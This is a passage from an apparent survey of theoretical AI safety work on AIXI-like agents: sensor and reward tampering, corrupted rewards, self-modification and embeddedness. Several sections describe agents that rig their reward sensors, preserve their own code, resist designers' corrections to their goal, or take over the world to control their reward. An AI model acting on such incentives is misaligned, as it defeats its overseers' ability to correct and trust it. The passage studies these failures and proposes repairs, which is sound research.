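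In the chess example, the agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which values a loss at +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses and rigs its sensor to report 1, only the mistaken function fits the evidence. Losing this way therefore has a value of 1, and the agent prefers it to the neutral position.

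Everitt and Hutter remove this incentive by restricting which actions the agent may take. In every state that an allowed action could produce, two forecasts of the reward have to agree:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

B predicts what the sensor will report, while C predicts what reward the state deserves according to the agent's current beliefs about the goal. In the lost position, the rigged sensor reports 1 with certainty, but C gives a reward of 1 a probability of only 1/3. The action fails the check. For actions that pass, the formula becomes simpler:

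$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u)$$

The value of losing is now 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can no longer gain by arranging what it will learn from them. Designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with five underlying states, each paired with an accurate sensor or one of three faulty ones. The ordinary agent always chose the sensor fixed at the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only among actions that passed the check, and under most settings all of those actions kept the sensor accurate.

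The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and how to construct such a C reliably is still an open problem. The check can also miss a broken sensor. Both utility functions predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes.

The sensor is also part of the world, so "the sensor reads 1" describes a state of the world just as "the floor is clean" does. Everitt and Hutter show that a utility function defined on the sensor's state can directly assign high utility to delusion, and that the observed rewards will always be consistent with that function. The goal therefore has to concern the part of the world outside the sensor.

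### When the reward cannot be trusted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well any agent can do if some of its rewards are false. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true environment. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its sensor by standing in the shower and so observes the maximum reward.

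If there is no limit on how the observed reward can be corrupted, no agent can solve the problem. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both in the shower and when it bakes a cake. In one world, baking is truly worth 1 and standing in the shower 0. In another, the true values are reversed. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly 1 per step, so it can do better in one only by doing worse in the other. The theorem extends this reasoning to all such pairs of worlds and shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible.

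Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, stay in any of them, and find many with high true reward, and that only a few states are corrupt. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. Even under these assumptions, they construct classes of worlds in which both agents have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the worst-case regret is 0.9 per step.

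The agent that aims at true reward fails because it lacks evidence. It learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken, so nothing contradicts the sensor's false reading. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another.

Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of which corrupts reports. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in room A and 1 in room B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent is told in each room that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. At least one room reports truthfully, and both give the same values, so the agent knows these values are correct.

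Let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be honest or from more than 2q different states. If at most two states can be corrupt, five are enough, because at least three of them will give the correct reward. Human evaluations delivered in a secure laboratory could meet the first condition, and stories that describe many situations could meet the second. An agent that learns only by watching a person act may meet neither, because it mostly sees evidence about states near its own.

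Without the limit on corruption, even an agent with decoupled feedback cannot tell a world where every report is true from one where every report is false in the same way.

Everitt and colleagues also try changing how the agent chooses. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with high observed reward and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret in the easy worlds is at most about 0.06 per step. This agent still aims at observed reward, so part of the damage in those worlds comes from always choosing the highest observed reward.

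### A message and what it refers to

In their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues raised the problem of the tidy room, where the reward might refer either to the room or to the act of sending the reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea interview about the paper, Cohen illustrates the problem with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward.

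Two models then fit all the agent's experience. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. According to the proximal model, the best plan is to control what the camera records and stop anyone from interfering, even if that means taking over the world.

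The argument depends on five assumptions, each of which could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | An agent designed to plan differently, as one of Cohen's own does |
| Its prior does not overwhelmingly favour the distal model | Chess, where "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model of the computer that keeps score |
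| It can test the models cheaply | An agent whose only actions are chess moves |
| It can gain lasting control over its reward | An agent without enough power |

AIXI considers every computable explanation of its reward and values information that raises its expected total reward. Whether the other assumptions hold depends on its prior, situation and available actions, so an AIXI that only played chess might never consider tampering.

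One interviewer suggested covering the number during training and telling the agent that such rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the trainers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits the training data just as well. Enough such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like people to study whether this could work.

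*Reward is not the optimization target* objects more broadly that training with reward does not necessarily produce an agent that would choose reward over finishing its task. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a model for planning. The objection is relevant to many trained systems but not to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

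Cohen's argument also applies to agents that learn a goal about the world. "The camera registers a 1" is a fact about the world, so an agent inferring what its reward refers to could conclude that it refers to this fact. Decoupled feedback helps only if the agent has good reason to trust most of its sources. If it suspects that all of them refer only to their own messages, more messages won't settle whether that is true.

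### Changing only the goal

To apply the test, we keep AIXI's boundary, prior, horizon and planner and replace its reward sum with a correct description of a clean floor. The robot in the two-command example then no longer prefers the fast command. AIμ, which knows there is a box, also avoids it. The percept-based goal is therefore necessary for the failure in this example. Hibbard's agents also replace the universal mixture with a single model, but he notes that Ring and Orseau's argument still works with that change, so the smaller set of hypotheses does not explain why his agents avoid the box.

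Moving the goal into the world removes the incentive only if the agent also has a trustworthy way to find out what the goal is. When the designers specify the goal, they give the agent this information. An agent that has to learn the goal from its rewards can behave exactly like a reward maximiser, as Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent does. Their fix required restricting the agent's actions, and the fix in the 2017 paper required evidence from other states.

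None of these changes makes a dualist agent account for damage to its hardware. If the robot wants a clean floor and an anvil hangs over its computer, its hypotheses still predict that its commands will reach the brush after the anvil falls, so it expects to finish the job. Decoupled feedback doesn't solve this either, because the proof assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out destruction.

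A world-based goal does give designers a new way to protect the machine: they can include "this computer is intact" in what the agent should value. The robot would then guard the computer as it might guard a vase, while still falsely believing that its own choices don't depend on it. This could prevent self-destruction, but the robot would still drop the anvil on the computer if it expected a large enough gain elsewhere.

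The choice of goal also affects how the agent values death. Wyeth and Hutter let designers assign a utility to a history that ends, so death no longer has to be worth 0. A history that ends with a clean floor could keep its full value, though agents that survive would still become overconfident.

### Does the agent have to find itself in its model?

Many world-based goals don't require the agent to recognise its own computer, which it could do only if the agent–world boundary were removed. To value John Smith's health, for example, the agent has to find John Smith in its model but doesn't have to locate itself.

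Other goals refer to the agent's senses or actions. Hibbard's examples use descriptions such as "the variable that the agent observes" and reward actions that match that variable. Everitt and Hutter's distinction between the sensor and the rest of the world also depends on knowing where the sensor is. A Cartesian agent can know this. In the anvil argument, the program that simulates the robot's world specifies which wires carry the robot's actions and percepts. The agent can therefore find its camera and arm in the model without finding the process that chooses its actions.

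The two repairs become linked when the goal concerns the process that makes the agent's decisions. "Keep this computer intact" needs only a description of an object, but "keep making good decisions" requires the agent to know which object makes its decisions. AIXI has no hypothesis that represents which object that is. Hibbard acknowledges that his framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, and suggests that a model of it would be useful when the agent considers changing its own hardware.

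Without a boundary, the agent's model of the floor would be stored in physical memory, so the agent could also delude itself by editing that memory to record the floor as clean. Hibbard proves that an agent would not choose to change its utility function, but he assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.

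## What changes when the world can read and rewrite the agent's code?

Programs on ordinary computers lack the protection Hibbard's proof assumes, since an engineer can inspect them and a virus can overwrite them. In papers from 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the protection in stages. They first let the world read the agent's code, then let the world rewrite it, and finally had the world run it.

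### Code the world can read

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) study agents modelled on AIXI that can change their own code, in a world that can read the code but not write to it. Being able to read the code is enough for the world to base reward on it as well as on the agent's actions. They illustrate this with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. In the version in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the world offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a program that can only repeat a default action.

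Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and expects a reward of 0.5 per step from its work, for a total of 50. The world offers a reward of 1 per step to any agent whose code is the simpleton's. Accepting would yield 100, so a reward maximiser accepts. If the offer is genuine only with probability p, and a simpleton otherwise earns nothing, the expected reward from accepting is 100p, so the agent accepts when p is above 0.5. With the delusion box, a one-step trial lowered the threshold to about 0.01. The agent can't run such a trial here because a simpleton cannot change itself back, so an agent that accepts a false offer loses all the reward it could still have earned.

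### A negotiator who reads the code

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a world of this kind to argue that AIXItl is not an ideal agent. In his five-step game on a small grid, a robot carries cargo worth $1 and a negotiator in the next cell carries cargo worth $100. The negotiator will trade only if it has proof that the robot will keep its side of the bargain. It doesn't have the computing power to simulate the robot's whole program, so it reads the first eight memory registers of the robot's computer. It drops its cargo only if it finds a short program there that will drop the $1 cargo at the next step and then wait.

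A small fixed program can win this game, but AIXItl cannot, even if the game repeats indefinitely and the robot keeps its memory between rounds. The negotiator reads the registers that hold AIXItl's program. AIXItl controls only one output register, and nothing it writes there changes the registers the negotiator reads.

This failure comes from the agent–world boundary. AIXI's definition gives the agent a single output channel, but a physical agent also affects the world through its code, its heat and anything else that others can observe. Incomputability can't be the cause, because AIXItl is computable. Ignorance isn't the cause either. If the robot ran AIμ in the same way, it would know exactly what the negotiator wanted and still have no action that provided it.

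Soares gives a second game in which the negotiator observes only heat. If both sides cooperate, each gets 2. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative negotiator, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which warms its computer. The negotiator defects whenever the computer warms up, and then both get 1. AIXItl searches through a huge number of programs at every step and cannot pause the search, so it gets 1 where a simpler robot would get 2. AIXItl fails here because its definition treats computation as having no effect on the world.

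Wyeth doubts that these games matter much, because he thinks such situations almost never occur in practice. He finds even the heat example far-fetched. He adds that AIXI has no code to read, because it is incomputable. Soares mostly avoids this objection by using AIXItl, but Wyeth points out that the result can depend on how one approximates AIXI.

Wyeth also compares AIXItl with a patient whose doctor will treat a fatal illness only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most people would fail for most patterns because they cannot control individual neurons, though they might be able to direct their attention to certain kinds of thoughts. He suggests giving an AIXI approximation a similar ability. An inner program would choose the computations of an outer layer and observe their results along with its ordinary percepts. Wyeth thinks this would bring the agent to human level on such tasks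 without abandoning AIXI's framework.

One of Soares's readers proposed a related repair. The robot saves a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl outputs, and then restores the backup. AIXItl's action is now a whole program, which can fill the first eight registers as the negotiator requires while the backup sits elsewhere in memory. The reader acknowledged that this AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that the world might interfere with the backup. Soares worried more generally that once AIXItl's output is connected to its code, the result is no longer AIXItl, and its known guarantees may not carry over.

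Both repairs give the agent more actions without changing its beliefs about the boundary. If they work, the agent fails in the trading game because it lacks an action, not because it holds a false belief. In the anvil problem, by contrast, the agent has the right action available but misjudges what will follow. A negotiator that also inspected the inner program or the backup could still refuse to trade.

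One could object that any agent loses in a world designed against it. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that once the world contains an agent's code, some environment will always give that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as all others in every such world. Soares's game is less arbitrary, because the negotiator trades with any robot that makes the commitment, whatever the rest of its program looks like. The game is still better evidence of AIXItl's limits than of how often those limits would matter.

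### Code the world can rewrite

In the paper that introduced the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the world write to the agent's code. At each step the agent outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next code. The world returns an observation o″ together with the code c that the agent will actually run next, which may differ from the proposal. The original code chooses the action a with the highest value after history h, where the value is

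$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',\,c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',\,c(h')\big)\Big],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here ρ is the agent's belief about what the world will return, u is its utility function, and w is the weight its horizon gives to that step. The new history h′ adds the latest action and percept to h. The important term is c(h′), the action the returned code would choose after h′. AIXI's formula has a maximum there because AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. The modifiable agent instead bases its calculation on the action its future code will choose, and that code may be worse.

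Suppose a robot can leave a window open and earn 0.6 in this step, or close it and earn 0.5. It expects to earn 5 over the rest of its life if its code stays intact. If the window is open, there is a 30% chance that rain will change the code into a program that earns nothing. If the robot assumes it will choose all its later actions as usual, it values the open window at 0.6 + 5 = 5.6 and the closed one at 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, so it leaves the window open. With the new equation, the open window is worth only 0.6 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, so the robot closes it.

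Unlike AIXI in the anvil argument, this agent can infer from a fact about its code that it may stop making choices. However, it still has to learn which events damage the code, so traps remain dangerous. Part of the agent–world boundary also remains, because an infinitely fast device outside the world runs the code. The world can therefore erase the program but cannot break or slow the processor.

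### When a reward maximiser only wants to survive

Ring and Orseau argue that with a delusion box and modifiable code, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. As long as the reward seeker has its original code, it can program the box to give a reward of 1. If the world replaces the code, the new program sets the reward to 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility at every step.

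Suppose a warehouse robot has 100 steps left. Its chance of losing its code is 1% per step on the open floor and 0.1% in a sealed room, so it can expect to survive about 63 steps on the floor or 95 in the room. Without a delusion box, it gets a reward of 0.8 per step on the floor and 0.1 in the room. Its expected total reward is about 50 on the floor and 10 in the room, so it works on the floor despite the danger. With the box, it gets 1 per step in either place. Its expected total is then about 63 on the floor and 95 in the room, so it stays in the room.

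The equivalence needs several special conditions:

- The only possible programs are the original agent and a simpleton that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The box can overwrite the reward while leaving the rest of the observation unchanged.
- Both agents have the same horizon.
- Both already know the true environment, as AIμ does.

The condition about the simpleton matters most. If the world could instead replace the agent with a one-line program that keeps setting the reward to 1, the reward seeker would lose nothing, while the survival agent would lose all its utility. A reward seeker therefore protects its code only because it needs the code to keep the reward high. It would also have no reason to resist replacement if rewards ran from −1 to 0, because the simpleton's 0 would then be the best possible reward.

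Ring and Orseau argue this only for a special case, though they think it has broader implications. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly in the long run but do not prove it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues informally for a similar conclusion, that even the possibility of tampering with its reward in the future gives an agent a strong reason to preserve itself.

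The equivalence holds only if the agent's goal is defined in terms of its percepts and the world can change its code. The delusion box makes the reward independent of the agent's work, so the only thing left to plan for is the threat to its code. Removing part of the boundary makes the agent protect itself, as one might want in the anvil problem, but the behaviour it protects is useless to its designers.

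Other goals produce different mixtures of behavior. Using the box would blind the goal-seeking agent to threats, so Ring and Orseau expect it either to find safety first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or to pursue its goal honestly if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder conflict, because it needs surprising information to stay safe but loses utility whenever something surprises it. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it would learn nothing if it became a simpleton, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

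### Why the survival agent can stop exploring

Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments the survival agent eventually stops exploring, even though an agent that wants to survive has a reason to learn about threats. In their example, action 1 leaves the code alone, while action 0 makes the world delete the code for one step and restore it at the next. The agent loses a point of utility each time, so the deletion works like a punishment.

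Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the possibility that action 0 has changed and now opens a shelter that would add 20 steps to its life. Trying the action gains 20p steps on average and loses 1 − p, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 1/21, or about 5%. Each new deletion makes the shelter less plausible. Once p falls below the threshold, the agent never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if the shelter opens later.

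Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian agent, which has a complete Cartesian boundary, stops trying its doubtful action for the same reason. The survival agent also stops, even though it can foresee changes to its own code, so the boundary is not necessary for this failure.

### An agent computed by the world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes the rest of the boundary in two more steps. Orseau and Ring first put the agent's memory into the world along with its code and call the result a space-embedded agent. The agent proposes its next state, and the world determines the actual one. Actions and percepts no longer need separate channels, because the world can read what the agent writes in its memory and write new information beside it. Such an agent can predict that engineers will replace its code to add a new sensor. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI and AIXItl cannot predict this even in principle.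 Neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility.

The next step is to have the world run the agent. In this space-time embedded model, the agent is a pattern of bits in the world, and the world's own laws determine how the pattern changes. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1)$$

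Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, γ_t is the weight of that step, and Π^l is the set of starting programs of at most l bits. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future action, but this one has only one, over the starting program. Physics determines everything after that. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the program's writers make a real choice, and that they are themselves part of the world.

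One illustration of the model uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Other patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. Suppose one candidate plans very well but needs five steps to work out a move, while another follows a crude rule and moves at once. If a glider arrives at step three, the second candidate does better because it has already moved. In AIXI's framework, both would finish computing their moves before the world changed.

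The model limits the agent's computation without a separate time limit, because the world determines how fast the agent runs. It also lets the world break the agent's processor, which was impossible in the earlier versions. The utility function can cover the whole grid, so the goal doesn't have to be about the agent's senses. But the model changes so much at once that if one of AIXI's failures disappeared in it, it would be hard to tell whether the boundary, the unlimited computation or the goal had caused that failure.

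Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Wyeth has also questioned whether the result should count as an agent, since the designers are simply choosing the object that works best in a particular world. Orseau and Ring themselves say we know too little about ρ, which represents our universe here. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) similarly starts by treating the environment as a universal computer that also simulates the agent.

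The model ranks programs by their results but doesn't specify how a good program would reason about itself. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to their code only if they can prove it is safe. If such an agent's logic can prove too much about itself, the logic is inconsistent and the agent may approve terrible changes, but if the logic can prove too little, the agent has to reject obviously good changes.

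### Three ways to value a change of code

The value equation for the modifiable agent contains two decisions that a designer could have made differently: which utility function judges the future, and which policy the agent expects to follow there. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three combinations. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it will have after its next action. If h is the history after the next percept, the value of the action is

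$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u'(h)+\gamma V^{\pi}(h)\big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h)+\gamma V^{\pi}(h)\big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that its code will stay the same. The realistic agent also uses its present goal but accounts for how a change to its code would affect its later actions.

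To see the difference, suppose a chess program has ten games left, wins 60% of its games, and values each win at 1. Before the first game, it has three options. It can leave itself alone. It can exploit a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which it will make careless moves and lose every game. Or it can overheat its processor to win one extra game immediately, which will damage its code so badly that it loses the other ten. Without discounting, the three agents assign these values:

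| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Replace the utility function | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Overheat the processor | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, the ignorant agent overheats its processor, and the realistic agent leaves its code alone. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent can combine any code change with any ordinary action, so the ignorant agent is exactly indifferent to code changes and may damage itself by accident. In this example, the extra game makes it prefer the damaging change.

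Everitt and colleagues say that agents designed on the assumption that actions never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI is one of these agents, which is why it may change its code or fail to guard it without wanting to. The hedonistic agent fails for a different reason. It would replace its goal even if it foresaw the effect on its play, because the new goal would give the lost games the highest possible score. Removing the boundary therefore doesn't help if the agent judges the future by the wrong goal.

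The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original goal, at least along the history that actually occurs. The agent gives every percept some probability, so a successor that would respond badly to any one of them has a lower expected value than the current policy. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same choices. Hibbard had shown that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, while this theorem covers all optimal policies.

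The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to its code will do, and that neither its utility nor its percepts depend on such changes. It also covers only changes the agent makes to itself, so it doesn't apply when the world rewrites the agent's code.

### A protected goal may still favour the delusion box

The realistic agent protects its goal, whether or not that goal is good. Suppose the chess program can also tamper with the software that runs the board to make it report a win after every game. The program's own code would stay the same, but it would stop playing properly and win no real games. If its goal is to win, tampering is worth 0 and honest play is worth 6, so the realistic agent doesn't tamper. If its goal is to receive reports of wins, tampering is worth 10, so it tampers.

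Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns the utility function and not the percepts that go into it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) draws the same distinction, between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. Ring and Orseau similarly argue that the Gödel machine's proofs that a rewrite is beneficial would not stop it from using the delusion box.

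Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent is already realistic in this sense. Its value equation uses its present utility function to evaluate the actions that its future code would choose. When that utility is a sum of sensed rewards, the agent uses the delusion box and protects its code so that it can keep using the box. The realistic agent also has a reason to resist correction. If the designers of the chess program tried to change its goal from reported wins to real ones, the corrected program would play honestly and receive six reports of wins instead of ten. The present program would count this as a loss of four points and try to prevent the change.

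Everitt and colleagues mention three remaining problems. One is resistance to correction. Another affects agents that are supposed to learn their goals. If learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. The third is that designers can add random exploration, but exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove it from its code. A repair that works for an agent with fixed code could therefore fail once the agent can edit itself.

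*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that lead an agent to accept updates. It treats the agent's goal as part of the state of the world, so the agent can foresee and evaluate a change of goal. Many goals assign no value to their own preservation, and an agent with such a goal resists updates only because a successor with a different goal would act differently. The transformation removes this incentive.

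The protection that the realistic agent gives to its goal also depends on nearly perfect planning. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices may each fall short of the best available value by up to ε. With a discount factor of γ per step and utilities between 0 and 1, they show that after t steps of possible self-modification, the loss in future value can be as large as

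$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A large loss far ahead counts for little today, so an agent that tolerates small errors may accept a successor that will later do very badly. With an error tolerance of ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and by step 67 it reaches 10, the greatest possible value. Inaccurate knowledge is less dangerous. An agent that plans perfectly but has a utility function that is off by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2, however long it runs.

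These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. But a physical agent has limited computation and cannot always find the best action, so the theorem about realistic agents offers little assurance about it. Replacing an ideal planner with a computable one can therefore add a failure. Tětek and colleagues still treat self-modification as a special kind of action by an agent outside the world, because without a boundary it is unclear which changes to the world count as changes to the agent.

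## Which failures arise because AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class?

A world that runs an agent's code must be able to compute whatever the agent computes. AIXI considers every lower semicomputable environment, but none of them can compute AIXI's own choices, so it has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. Incomputability alone does not explain this problem, because some computable agents also have it and some incomputable agents avoid it.

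### How far AIXI is from computable

Mathematicians rank incomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy. A halting oracle is an imagined device that reports whether a program will ever finish. A computer could solve the problems at each level if it had a halting oracle for the level below. The lowest levels differ in the kind of estimate that an ordinary program can give.

| Level | What an ordinary program can produce | Example |
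|---|---|---|
| Computable | An estimate within any error requested in advance | A near-optimal AIμ in a computable environment |
| Lower semicomputable | Estimates that only rise towards the answer, with an unknown error | AIXI's mixture of environments |
| Limit computable | Estimates that may rise and fall before they settle, with an unknown error | A near-optimal AIXI |

Estimates of the probability of AIXI's next percept can fall as well as rise. This probability is the probability of the longer history divided by that of the shorter one, and a program can approximate both from below. If the current estimates are 0.1 for the longer history and 0.2 for the shorter, the ratio is 0.5. If the estimate for the shorter history then rises to 0.25, the ratio falls to 0.4. If the estimate for the longer history later rises to 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.8. The program can never determine whether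 the ratio will change again.

AIXI also has to pick the action with the highest value, which is harder than estimating the values. Suppose the estimates for the red and blue buttons are both 0.500 after a million steps of computation. The true values may be equal, or blue may be better by 0.0001. If they are equal, further computation may never reveal it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows that ties can raise an optimal policy one level above the limit-computable functions. An agent that accepts any action within a small error ε of the best doesn't have to detect ties, so this version of AIXI is limit computable. The error can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older.

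Leike and Hutter describe exact AIXI as not limit computable, but their strongest proof concerns Hutter's older value formula, which counts only rewards in histories that never end. Under that formula, even a near-optimal AIXI is not limit computable for some choices of the universal machine. Under the newer formula, they prove that exact AIXI is never computable and is at most one level above limit computable, which leaves its exact level open.

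### Why the best response escapes the class

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is incomputable. If a program could run AIXI's policy, another program could use it to build a hostile environment. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. The environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some prior weight, say 1/1,000.

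When AIXI acts in the hostile environment, it always does what AIXI would do, so its reward is always 0. Its predictions along its own history converge to the truth, so the average reward it expects eventually falls below 1/1,000. But the hostile environment fits that history perfectly, so its weight is still at least 1/1,000. In that environment, any other action brings a reward of 1 forever, so deviating has an expected value of at least 1/1,000. AIXI would then prefer to deviate from its own policy, which is impossible because AIXI by definition takes the action with the highest expected value.

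The construction works against any deterministic agent that best-responds to a class rich enough that it would contain an opponent built from the agent itself. It can fail for a small class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by defecting, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a set step or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent's defection seems close and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class.

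This no longer holds if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected may now want to offer cooperation again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. Leike and colleagues consider the outcome typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

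Adding the missing strategy to the hypothesis class can start a regress. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the second player expects heads every time and so always shows tails. If we add "always tails" to the first player's hypotheses, the first player may learn to show tails, which the second player had ruled out. If we then add that possibility to the second player's hypotheses, the second player becomes a learner that reacts to past moves, and the first player has no hypothesis about such a learner. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the class has to be a fixed point, meaning it already contains the best responses to itself.

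### What AIXI loses when it meets an equal

An agent has a grain of truth if the true environment, including any agents in it, is in its hypothesis class. Its mixture ξ then never falls too far below the true probabilities μ:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;c\,\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\quad\text{for every } t$$

Here c is positive and does not depend on t, and it can be the prior weight of μ. The inequality limits the agent's total prediction loss to a multiple of log(1/c), however long the history. An environment that contains another AIXI isn't lower semicomputable, so AIXI has no such guarantee there.

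AIXI still gives the other agent's behaviour some probability, because every finite history fits some program, if only one that lists it move by move. But a list of 1,000 patternless binary moves takes about 1,000 bits and does not predict move 1,001. The usual guarantee of accurate prediction is missing, but this does not show that two AIXIs would mispredict each other, since AIXI might still find patterns that predict its opponent well.

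Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in a repeated game, Bayesian players with a grain of truth eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem does not cover two AIXIs, because neither has a hypothesis that describes the other.

AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis class causes less trouble when AIXI acts alone, because it plans its actions rather than predicting them. The absence becomes a problem if the world contains a copy of AIXI or if the agent has to predict its own behaviour.

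### Joint AIXI and the copied bit

In joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, each hypothesis ν_i predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. After a history h and a possible next action a, the agent predicts the next percept e as follows:

$$\xi_U(e\mid h\,a)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}\;\nu_i(e\mid h\,a)$$

The fraction is the weight of hypothesis i after the agent updates on its own action. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under hypothesis A, the agent presses red with probability 0.9, and pressing red gives no reward. Under hypothesis B, it presses red with probability 0.1, and pressing red gives a reward of 1. When joint AIXI considers pressing red, the weight of A rises to 0.9, so it expects a reward of 0.1. AIXI would keep the weights equal and expect 0.5. Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action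 as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what happens next.

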